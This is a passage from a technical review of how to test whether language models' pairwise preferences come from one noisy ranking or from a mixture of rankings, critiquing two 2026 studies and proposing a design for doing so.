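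With up to five options, a random utility model can produce a set of pairwise probabilities exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. With six options, satisfying the inequality is no longer enough. Suppose a language model compares three runners and their three coaches. It always picks a coach over another coach's runner, and it picks at 50/50 between a coach and their own runner, between two runners, and between two coaches. Every triple satisfies the inequality. But no ranking that fits the choices it always makes can put two runners above their own coaches, because runner 1 would be above coach 1, who is above runner 2, who is above coach 2, who is above runner 1. In a random utility model, the probabilities that each runner beats their own coach could therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5.

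For seven options, Wasson and colleagues therefore listed all 5,040 rankings and used a computer to check whether any mix of them would reproduce the 21 observed probabilities. Listing every ranking is impossible for 50 options, which have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ rankings. A violation of the triangle inequality would still show that no random utility model fits, but the probabilities can satisfy the inequality even when no such model fits.

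Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality are independent conditions. In one of Wasson and colleagues' examples, a model always picks A over B, always picks B over C, and picks A over C half the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity, but no random utility model could produce them, because every ranking in use would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C.

### Four examples

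| Model | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rankings in rotation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | holds |
| A cycle of 0.9 at each step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | fails | fails | fails |
| A ranking and its reverse, equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | holds | holds | holds |
| One ranking with unequal noise | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.84 | holds | fails | holds |

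The rotating rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from the earlier example, each used a third of the time. The majority answers form a cycle, so no single ranking fits unless the model gets some pair wrong more than half the time. The three probabilities around the cycle add up to 2, the maximum for a random utility model, so this is the strongest cycle such a model can produce with equal probabilities at each step. To reach this maximum, every ranking in use must agree with two of the three steps. Only these three rankings do, and they must be used equally often to produce these probabilities.

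When the cycle is weaker, more than one mix of rankings can explain the choices. If the probability at each step is 0.6, the model could be using the three rankings for 60% of its answers and choosing at random for the rest. It could also be using them for 80% of its answers and their reverses for the other 20%.

A weak cycle can also come from a rule that isn't a ranking. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people gambles ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00, through an 8/24 chance of $4.75, up to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in the chance of winning will take the bigger prize when choosing between neighbours on this list, but will prefer the last gamble to the first. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) offered such gambles to 20 language models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. Of the 330 cycles in the majority answers,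 222 went in the direction this rule predicts. A model that followed the rule with enough noise could make each choice in the cycle with probability 0.6 without having several rankings.

The three probabilities of 0.9 in the cycle add up to 2.7, and no random utility model can produce a total above 2. Adding errors at a constant rate doesn't raise this limit, because they have the same effect as sometimes using the reverse ranking. This model's answers must therefore depend on something besides a ranking drawn from a fixed distribution. A cycle with 0.7 at each step also exceeds the limit, but its total is only 2.1, and it would take about 270 answers per pair for that to be two standard errors above 2. Reading the probabilities directly from the model avoids this sampling error.

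A model that uses a ranking and its reverse equally often satisfies all three conditions, even though its preferences conflict as much as possible. Its separate answers look exactly like coin flips. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026), a paper on the human ratings used to train AI systems, points out a third possibility, that the chooser would rather have answered "neither" and picked at random because the question didn't allow it.

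Passing the triangle inequality is weak evidence of several rankings. If the three pairwise choice probabilities for A, B and C were drawn at random between 0 and 1, they would satisfy it two thirds of the time. Song and colleagues tested each model under 30 combinations of gambles and wording. The average number of combinations that a random utility model could explain rose from 25.2 at a temperature of 0.2 to 28.1 at a temperature of 2. They attribute this rise to higher temperatures pushing every probability towards 0.5, not to more coherent preferences.

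As an example of unequal noise, suppose a model values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0 on average. Its valuations vary between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and B but 2 for C, perhaps because it has little information about C. In Thurstone's formula, P(A,B) is almost exactly 1, P(B,C) is Φ(1/√4.01), or 0.69, and P(A,C) is Φ(2/√4.01), or 0.84. The model picks A over C less reliably than A over B, which violates strong transitivity, even though its average values form a single ranking.

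The main test by Chawla and colleagues looks for violations of strong transitivity. They describe it as a test of random utility models, but they use that term only for models in which every option has independent noise of the same kind. Violations can rule out these models, but not a single ranking in which some options are noisier than others, as in the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

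### Why separate answers can't identify the rankings

"One ranking with noise" and "several rankings" can be two descriptions of the same probabilities. In the example of unequal noise, each random draw of values puts the three options in the order A-B-C about 69% of the time, A-C-B about 15% and C-A-B about 16%. A model that kept three exact rankings and used them in these proportions would give the same answers at the same rates, so the example also fits the definition of several rankings. The Bradley–Terry model can likewise be rewritten as a random draw of rankings.

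Economists have the same problem with people. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2026) shows that a person with fixed tastes who makes mistakes may be impossible to tell apart, from choices alone, from a person with fluctuating tastes who makes none. The amount of noise found in the data therefore depends on the assumed model. Banzhaf reanalysed a survey about restoring ecosystems in the southern Appalachians. The average error needed to explain the choices was about $75 under a standard model, but only about $0.75 under a model that assumed no formula for utility and minimised the errors.

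Separate answers determine little about the share of each ranking, because there are more unknown shares than choice probabilities. Three options have six possible rankings, which leaves five unknown shares (the sixth follows because they add up to 1) but only three choice probabilities, one for each pair. Seven options have 5,039 unknown shares and 21 probabilities. Liang's result that choices rarely identify a set of rankings is another form of this problem.

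Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what remains unknown for a single question. Suppose many sources each answer once, and 70% of the answers are A. Every source might pick A 70% of the time, or 70% of the sources might always pick A while the other 30% always pick B. It is also possible that 60% of the answers are coin flips by sources with no preference and the other 40% are firm choices of A. Any test that uses only these answers must be wrong at least half the time in one of these cases, however many answers it uses. Similarly, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a large class of statistical methods, those that minimise an average error, cannot reliably estimate how widely preferences vary between people without knowing who gave which answer.

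The problem can become solvable if we assume a formula for the choice probabilities. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that when answers come from two Bradley–Terry components and there are at least five items, the pairwise probabilities almost always determine both sets of scores and how often each applies. Four items give only six probabilities for seven unknowns, whereas five items give ten probabilities for nine unknowns.

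"Almost always" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the scores are drawn at random from a continuous range. Statisticians call this generic identifiability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) contrasts it with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. One exception is an equal mix of a set of scores and its exact reverse, which makes every probability 0.5 whatever the scores are. Two nearly opposite components are identifiable in principle, but recovering them could take a very large number of answers.

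The formula for choice probabilities also has to be right. A single Bradley–Terry component can't fit the example of unequal noise, because it always satisfies strong transitivity. But two components fit it almost perfectly, one with a weight of 69% that puts C far below A and B, and one with a weight of 31% that puts B far below A and C and treats A and C as nearly equal. A researcher who fitted this mixture would wrongly conclude that the language model has two preferences, when it has one ranking and noisier choices involving C.

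Chawla and colleagues' method is open to this error. It assumes that the model draws a new component for every comparison, so it can separate the components only by relying on the shape of the Bradley–Terry formula. It recovered up to four components well in simulations, but the simulated answers came from the same formula, so they can't show whether the method's assumptions are true of a language model.

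### Several answers from the same draw

We can separate these explanations better by collecting several answers that depend on the same draw. Suppose we ask a model to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C in one run. The three answers can form a cycle if the model draws a new ranking for each answer, but not if it keeps one ranking for the whole run. The table shows how often cycles would occur.

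| Model | Runs with a cycle, new draw for every answer | Runs with a cycle, one draw per run |
|---|---|---|
| Three rankings in rotation | 33% | 0% |
| A ranking and its reverse, equally often | 25% | 0% |
| One ranking with unequal noise | 11% | 0% |

Coin flips also give 25%, so a model that alternates between a ranking and its reverse can be distinguished from a random one only if each ranking lasts for more than one answer. The model that follows each step of a cycle with probability 0.9 must produce a cycle in at least 70% of runs, no matter how its answers depend on each other. This is because its runs agree with an average of 2.7 of the three steps, and a run without a cycle agrees with at most two.

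Repeating a question within a unit also helps distinguish several rankings from one noisy ranking. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as the variance between units in their average answer, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. They prove that it equals twice the difference between the rate at which answers from different units disagree and the rate at which repeated answers from the same unit disagree. Suppose half the units prefer A, half prefer B, and all make errors 10% of the time. Two answers from different units disagree 50% of the time, but two from the same unit disagree only 18% of the time, so persistent disagreement is 0.64. If every unit instead answers by coin flip, both rates are 50% and persistent disagreement is zero.

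Repeating a question doesn't separate coin flips from a lack of preference, since a unit's answers vary in both cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that telling them apart requires letting some respondents answer "neither". A language model that answers "neither" could be indifferent or could be refusing to discuss the topic.

Many statistical methods for finding several rankings need answers grouped by who gave them. Zhang and colleagues list several that rely on either a few or all of the comparisons from the same user. Banzhaf likewise notes that a method that assumes no formula for utility can identify differences in taste only with repeated choices from each person or group.

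With people, we know which answers belong together, but a language model usually keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the new prompt includes the earlier text. Two requests with an identical prompt are therefore independent draws, and grouping them into a "run" would not link them. If the model did switch between rankings, we could see it only when something carried the choice of ranking from one answer to the next, such as text the model has already written or a prompt that several requests share.

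### A design for one model

These requirements suggest how to adapt Seror's procedure to a single model:

1. Choose about seven items and decide what counts as a unit before collecting any answers.
2. Ask each unit about all 21 pairs, randomising the order and labels of the options.
3. Check each unit's answers for cycles.
4. Draw a few pairs at random from each unit, sort the units into types, and repeat to find the co-typing rates.
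5. Do the same with random answers and with simulated answers from one noisy ranking.
6. Test whether the types predict answers that the sorting did not use.

Choices can be grouped by run, prompt or persona. Comparing runs that start from the same prompt tests whether the model switches between rankings by itself. Comparing prompts with different wordings tests whether the ranking depends on the wording. Comparing personas tests whether the model can apply several rankings when told to play different characters, which is a much weaker claim about its own preferences.

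If wordings are the units, the researcher should analyze the answers to each wording separately, because averaging them can create a cycle that neither wording produces. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one wording gives P(A,B) = 0.9, P(B,C) = 0.6 and P(A,C) = 0.9, which fits the ranking A-B-C. Another gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same pairs, which fits B-C-A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Averaging can also hide cycles. If one wording gives a cycle with probabilities of 0.9 and another gives the opposite cycle, every pair averages to 0.5, which a random utility model can explain.

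Because step 3 checks all 21 pairs, a run is unlikely to pass by luck, but most runs that follow one ranking with 10% errors would also fail. With prompts or personas, the researcher can repeat each question in separate requests and use the majority answers. For single runs, a sorting method that tolerates some errors may work better. *Extracting preference relations from data* clusters each participant's full set of forced choices around transitive rankings, so a run with a few errors could still be grouped with the ranking it most resembles.

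Drawing only some of the pairs in step 4 lets units with similar rankings share a type. Suppose each unit contributes five pairs. Two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items then conflict only if both draws include that pair, which happens with probability (5/21)², or about 6%. A ranking and its exact reverse conflict whenever the draws share a pair, which happens 79% of the time. They can also conflict through longer loops. The co-typing rate can then reflect how much two units disagree.

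Errors also produce conflicts. Two runs with the same ranking and 10% errors would directly contradict each other in about 20% of such draws, more often than two error-free runs with slightly different rankings would. A low co-typing rate is therefore evidence of a second ranking only if it is lower than one noisy ranking would produce.

The simulated answers in step 5 should allow for unequal noise, which the researcher can do without a formula by shuffling each pair's recorded answers among the runs. This keeps every pairwise probability the same but breaks any link between answers in the same run. If the model has one ranking and its errors are independent, even if unequal, the shuffled runs should contain about as many cycles as the real ones. If each run follows a ranking or its reverse, the real runs contain no cycles, but for any three items, about a quarter of the shuffled runs contain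 one.

Suppose one model follows a ranking 70% of the time and its reverse 30% of the time, while another has a single ranking and makes errors 30% of the time. The prediction in step 6 can tell them apart if the first model keeps the same ranking for a whole run. Guessing the majority answer is right 70% of the time for both models. Looking at some of a run's answers to see which ranking it follows raises the accuracy to 100% for the model with two rankings, but it stays at 70% for the model with one.

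Telling several rankings apart from one noisy ranking requires leaving out some answers from each run. Chawla and colleagues instead left out all the answers to certain pairs and predicted how often the model would choose each option. Their test can show that a mixture of rankings fits the overall probabilities better than one ranking does, but it can't show that answers from the same run come from the same ranking.

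Even a successful prediction would leave some ambiguity between several rankings and one noisy ranking. In the example of unequal noise, if the model drew its value for C once per run and kept it, its answers would be linked in the same way as answers from several rankings. The two explanations would then differ mostly in how they describe the model, although such noise would probably produce rankings in which only C moved up or down.

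### Answers that influence each other

When a model answers several questions in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones, which can create rankings that did not exist beforehand. Suppose a model is indifferent between A, B and C but tries not to contradict itself. It chooses at random between A and B, and between B and C. If those answers imply a preference between A and C, it chooses accordingly. No run contains a cycle, different runs follow different rankings, and a few answers from a run help predict the rest, so the model appears to have drawn a ranking at the start of each run.

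Changing the order of the questions can reveal this. B appears in both of the first two questions, so it ranks in the middle in half the runs, compared with a third if all six rankings were equally likely. If the run instead begins with two questions about A, A ranks in the middle half the time. The order of the questions would not affect a ranking the model already had.

Earlier answers can also make a model less consistent. Song and colleagues gave twelve of their models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new question. On average, the record reduced the number of combinations of gambles and wording in which the models satisfied weak transitivity from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that a random utility model could explain from 26.4 to 16.7. The order of the questions mattered a great deal. For one version of Llama 2, a random utility model could explain all 30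 combinations under one order and none under another.

The models were fairly small or old and answered without reasoning, so current models may behave differently. But the result means a researcher can't assume that one ranking stays active throughout a conversation. Earlier answers could cause a cycle within a run even if the model would be consistent without them.

One solution is to have the model write a short passage about how it will judge the options, then ask about each pair in a separate request that begins with that passage. The answers would share a starting point, but no answer could influence another. Treating each passage as a unit, the researcher could repeat each question many times per passage, which would reduce errors and allow Saravanan and colleagues' comparison of disagreement within and between units. This would test whether the model's own writing selects a ranking.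 It would miss any switching that happens after the passage, and the passage itself might make the model more consistent than usual.

### The closest existing study

No published study seems to apply this whole design to one model. Seror used subsampling and sorting on language models, but treated each whole model as a unit. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, because they compare several personas within the same model. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B to choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a separate set of utilities to each persona's choices.

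Some personas had quite different preferences. For Gemma, the utilities of the default assistant and an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.15, so the two rankings were nearly unrelated rather than opposite. But fitting one set of utilities to each persona assumes that each has a single noisy ranking. Gilg and colleagues were studying how the model represents preferences internally, and did not test whether each persona's choices were rationalizable or sort the personas into types. Their results show that instructions can change which tasks a model prefers, but not whether the model switches between rankings when the instructions stay the same.

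## Does one model answer from several rankings?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a single model chooses from several rankings, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted a model's choices better than one ranking did, and concluded that a language model resembles a parliament more than a single agent. Wasson and colleagues found little evidence that models sample from several rankings, and found that one ranking could explain a model's choices when those choices were orderly.

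Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies treated their data. Neither study can show that a model picks a ranking and keeps it for several answers, because every question in both was a separate request.

### Testing for one ranking with equal noise

In four tasks, Chawla and colleagues asked the models which person a runaway car should hit, which of two jokes is funnier, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars, so the researchers could also analyse human answers to them.

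They first tested whether the choices fit a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every option. They ordered the items by average win rate and checked how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. They compared the average shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets in which an item's chance of winning depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates.

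The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. It was still larger within each combination of wording and order, so pooling different prompts can't fully explain the difference. But the simulation uses the gap between items' average win rates to approximate the gap between their scores, which is what the chance of winning depends on with one noisy ranking. This approximation is good only when the scores are close together.

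The effect also varied in size, with the typical excess shortfall ranging from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the car dilemmas. With enough answers, a test like this can detect departures from a single ranking that are too small to matter.

### How many components the models needed

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five components, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores and its own share of random choices. The table shows the effective number of components, exp(−Σ w ln w), where w is the weight of each component. Two equally weighted components count as 2. The human answers had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which count as about 2.6. A dagger marks fits for which the estimation procedure did not converge properly.

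| | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

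Nineteen of the 28 fits to language models found clearly more than one component. The two highest counts, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the cap of five. They could mean that the model has many rankings, or that a mixture is the wrong description and the procedure used all its components to approximate something else. In simulations, the procedure was less accurate with five components than with fewer.

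The uncertainty ranges are narrow, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek on the car dilemmas, but they are valid only if the mixture formula is correct. The count also doesn't measure how much the components disagree, because two components with the same ranking but different amounts of noise still count as two.

### The two Gemma models and the human answers

One component was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas. It ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The largest human component is similar, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The second human component is roughly the reverse, ranking law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, above children and pregnant women. The third is unrelated to Gemma 4's ranking.

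The human data combine many people's answers, so these components probably reflect disagreement between people. They don't show whether any one person switches between rankings. For a single language model, the same result would have to mean that the model switches between rankings.

The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B had two main components, neither of which matches a human one. Under one of them, the model spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. The two Gemma models' overall rankings correlate at only 0.06. Chawla and colleagues conclude that alignment succeeded in the newer model but not in the older one. But the newer model is also larger, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of size from that of newer training. The conclusion also depends on taking the most common human ranking as the right target.

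Gemma 3's strange components also make it harder to say that the mixture has found coherent sets of values. Every component is a list of scores, so it is transitive by construction. A component that nobody can describe may just be the set of scores that best fit the choices the first component didn't explain.

A violation of strong transitivity isn't evidence of several rankings either. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4's excess shortfall was 0.033, larger than gpt-oss-20b's 0.026, yet Gemma 4 had one component in the mixture and gpt-oss-20b had almost four. Something other than extra rankings must cause Gemma 4's violations. Across 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the shortfall and the number of components is only about 0.3.

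### Several components in factual questions

Four of the seven models had about two or more components for questions about half-lives, and four had more than two for city populations. OLMo had twice as many for populations as for the car dilemmas. If the components came from conflicting values, the models should have only one for factual questions like these.

Chawla and colleagues explain this as "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, makes such errors about Denver, the 19th-largest American city. Two of the model's components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank Denver third, nearly level with New York, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. An appendix gives a violation rate of 42% for the same model and task, apparently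 by a different measure. Qwen 2.5 14B has a similar problem with Louisville.

This looks like the earlier example of one ranking with unequal noise, with Denver as the noisy option. A model with a poor estimate of Denver's population might place it near the top in some answers and near the bottom in others, while keeping most other cities in order. Calling this "several rankings" isn't wrong, but it suggests that the model orders the whole list in several different ways, when it is inconsistent about only a few cities.

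The same could be true of the car dilemmas. Each item combines a type of person with whether they are crossing legally, and a model could be as unsure about some of these combinations as DeepSeek is about Denver. Chawla and colleagues attribute the components to plural values in moral tasks and to confusion in factual ones, but that distinction comes from the topic of the questions, and nothing in the fitted mixtures distinguishes plural values from confusion.

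### What the mixture predicted

A five-component mixture has about 250 parameters for 50 items, while a single Bradley–Terry ranking has about 50. To check that the mixture wasn't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and predicted the choice probabilities in the fifth.

The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. It improved predictions most on the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations. The researchers plot these gains but don't give the numbers, so it is hard to say how large they are in practice.

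On jokes and populations, the procedure found several components that hardly improved its predictions, which is a reason not to read the component counts as numbers of real rankings. The paper attributes the small gains to the models being close to having one component on these tasks, but in its own table, five of the seven models had more than one component for jokes, and OLMo had almost five for populations.

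Both baselines in this comparison were single rankings with equal noise across items, and one also had added coin flips. A fairer competitor would be a single ranking with a separate noise level for each item, like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted to other models. It would need only about 100 adjustable numbers and could fit an item like Denver. If it predicted the left-out pairs as well as the mixture did, there would be no need for several rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their method can't distinguish several components from noise that is correlated across items.

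### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues worked with far fewer options and didn't fit a mixture. They took one-sentence stories from an existing psychological collection. Each story describes a violation of one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They made six blocks of seven stories, from the most severe to the least, and asked five models about all 21 pairs in each block in both orders, which gives 60 sets of 21 probabilities.

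They tested each set in three ways. A set fits one ranking if the majority answers contain no cycle. It fits one ranking decisively if the model also follows that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. It fits a mixture if some random utility model reproduces all 21 probabilities. The last column of the table counts the blocks in which both orders gave the same ranking or the same cycles.

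| Model | One ranking (of 12 sets) | Decisively | Mixture | Same result in both orders (of 6 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

All 13 sets that fit a mixture of rankings also fit a single ranking, so allowing several rankings explained no additional sets. The other 24 sets fit neither.

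The choices within a single set were quite orderly, although Wasson and colleagues see these results as a sign of weak structure. The models' answers fit one ranking in 60% of sets, whereas random answers would do so only 0.24% of the time. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contained just one cycle, while random answers would produce almost nine on average. Reversing one answer would remove that cycle, so in 51 of the 60 sets the model followed one ranking on at least 20 of the 21 pairs.

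One cycle in the second block appeared in both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek under both orders, so it is harder to dismiss as a near-tie that went the wrong way, as a single cycle usually can be. It involves a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. The models may weigh different considerations in each comparison, or they may switch between rankings here, although no mixture of rankings fitted any of the four sets of choices exactly.

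### How strict the mixture test was

The test for a mixture is much stricter than the test for one ranking. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and its error rate on each pair is the share of answers that go against that ranking. The triangle inequality requires the error rate on A and C to be no more than the other two error rates combined. If the model picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 98% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 97% of the time fails, even though it almost always follows a single ranking.

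Wasson and colleagues allowed for rounding in how computers store decimals. Their paper has a placeholder where the size of this tolerance should be, but a tolerance for rounding would be far smaller than one percentage point, so the test is effectively exact.

Decisive models can have this problem too. If the 21 error rates were random numbers between zero and some limit, about six of the 35 triples would break the rule on average, whether the limit was 10% or 0.1%. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the mixture test, including the only decisive set from Llama 4. Yet a mixture that used the model's ranking 95% of the time and its reverse 5% of the time would come within five percentage points of every probability in those sets.

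The figure of 13 out of 60 is therefore a poor measure of how many sets a mixture could fit approximately. The distance from each set to the nearest mixture would be a better measure. Wasson and colleagues have released all 60 sets of probabilities, so other researchers could calculate it.

The exact test also makes comparisons with people misleading. The design follows *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025), in which all 28 participants' choices were consistent with one noisy ranking and also with a mixture of rankings. But researchers can only estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices, so their tests have to allow for sampling error. In another human study, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, each participant made 15 choices per pair. If the true probability were 90%, an estimate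 from 15 choices would have a standard error of almost eight percentage points, which is enough to hide the small deviations that made some language models fail.

In earlier work from the same research group, Song and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles in 2025. They sampled answers, combined both orders and used a test that allowed for sampling error. Only 11 of their 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Gambles may be easier to rank than moral violations, but the less strict test probably explains part of the difference.

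### What changed when the order changed

In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the order of the two stories in each prompt changed the ranking or the cycles. The 26 include small changes as well as large ones. In GPT-5.2's first block, the only change was that authority and sanctity swapped places.

In the published rankings, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had nine blocks in which both orders produced a ranking, and at most three of the 21 comparisons in each block differed between the two orders. Grok, Gemini and Llama had five such blocks, and 17 to 20 of the 21 comparisons reversed in each.

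On almost every pair, these three models gave the same number after the stories swapped places, so the story they chose changed. Such a complete reversal is hard to explain as a second set of moral values opposite to the first. It could come from a habit of choosing one position, or from an error in matching the recorded numbers to the stories. In either case, the reversed rankings are not evidence that a model has two preferences.

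Biases of this kind are common in moral tests. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that the way researchers presented the options had distorted earlier results about what models prefer.

Differences between blocks are weaker evidence of inconsistency, because each block contains different stories. GPT-5.2 ranked the sanctity violation fifth or sixth in the first block, where it was a drunk man propositioning people in a bar, and first in the third block, where it was a woman having sex with a recently dead loved one. A single ranking of all 42 stories could easily produce both results. Those results conflict only with the assumption that a model ranks abstract principles and applies that ranking to every example.

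### What averaging created and what it recovered

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets. The averages for GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok all fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. In all four averages, physical care ranked first and loyalty last, as they did for most people in the human experiment. But none of Gemini's separate sets had fit a mixture. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact and say the average rankings matched none of the separate ones.

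That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not of GPT-5.2, whose average ranking is the same as its fourth-block ranking in both orders.

Averaging makes it easier for a mixture to fit. If two sets each fit a mixture, their average must too, because it combines the two mixtures, and sets that don't fit can still have an average that does. If a model's ranking nearly reverses when the order changes, its averages will tend to be close to 50%, where a mixture can always fit. Averaging can also destroy a ranking. None of Llama 4's separate sets had more than five cycles, but their average had 11, more than coin flips would typically produce.

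Averaging each model's rankings may still have recovered a sense, shared by the four models, of how bad these stories are. Human raters had scored how wrong each story was, and the physical-care story scored higher than the loyalty story in every block. In the fourth block, for instance, a woman swerves to run over a squirrel, while a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for a rival team. If we rank the principles by their average human scores, the four models' average rankings agree with that order on 16 to 18 of the 21 pairs. This doesn't show that the models value physical care above loyalty in general.

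Averaging over both orders of the options is a sensible way to cancel a model's habit of favoring one position, as long as the habit isn't so strong that it hides the effect of the content. Averaging over different stories requires the much stronger assumption that they all measure the same thing.

### Why the two studies disagree

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders. This resembles the averaged analysis by Wasson and colleagues, in which four of the five models did fit a mixture. Some of the components could therefore be effects of the prompt. Two of the four wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian for the joke task. If the model ranked jokes differently in that role, the pooled answers would contain two rankings even though each prompt produced only one.

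Researchers could test this with the existing data by fitting the mixture separately to each combination of wording and order, or by checking whether the component weights change between combinations. Strong transitivity fails within every combination, but that doesn't settle the question, because unequal noise would also cause such failures.

The studies also differ in that Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking with equal noise, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture fits exactly. Both answers can be right. For example, if the probabilities are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97, a mixture can come within one percentage point of all three and still fail the exact test.

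A mixture of Bradley–Terry components is a random utility model, so it always satisfies the triangle inequality. Chawla and colleagues could therefore check their data for triples that violate the inequality by more than sampling error allows. If they found many, their mixture would be wrong even if it predicted well, though finding few would not rule out unequal noise.

Differences in models and tasks may also matter, since no model appears in both studies. Chawla and colleagues used models with at most 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Wasson and colleagues mostly used larger commercial models. In both studies, some of the more capable models came closest to one ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most orderly model in Wasson and colleagues' study, and in Chawla and colleagues' study a single component was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on three of four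 tasks. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models choose more consistently, although Gemma 4's choices about jokes are an exception because they took three components to describe.

One noisy ranking per prompt seems to explain the evidence with fewer assumptions than several rankings that a model switches between. The noise seems larger for some options than for others, and the format of the question can change or reverse the ranking. Neither study ruled out switching, and a few results, such as the cycle that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek share, don't fit a single ranking well.

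### Models that reason before answering

Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in every model, so their results don't cover many current systems as people use them. Chawla and colleagues included some models that write out their reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B, and recorded the answer that followed. These models are small, and OLMo may have reasoned very little, since its four tasks took 0.7 hours in total, about as long as Gemma 3's, while DeepSeek's took 44 hours.

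DeepSeek made its 14B model by training a version of Qwen 2.5 14B to reason, so comparing the two roughly shows the effect of reasoning. They had similar numbers of components for half-lives, jokes and city populations. On the car dilemmas, the DeepSeek model had 4.89 components and the Qwen model had 2.81. Reasoning therefore didn't reduce the number of components, though the two models also differ in other parts of their training.

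Reasoning does seem to help when a question has a calculable answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often and tended to choose the gamble with the highest expected value. Calculating expected values produces a ranking of the gambles, but a model has no comparable calculation for deciding whether to sacrifice an athlete or an executive.

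*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on moral questions. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with various amounts of reasoning, in 1.35 million separate requests. The study compared answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" while varying the order and labels of the options. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no" on both questions, scoring −0.91 on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible lean towards "no". Reasoning moved the score 0.70 closer to zero.

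Reasoning didn't remove every bias. With reasoning at its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no position bias but still favoured a particular answer word. At the low setting, it produced no reasoning in 96.5% of requests, even when asked to reason. A study that compares models with reasoning "on" and "off" therefore needs to check how much reasoning they wrote.

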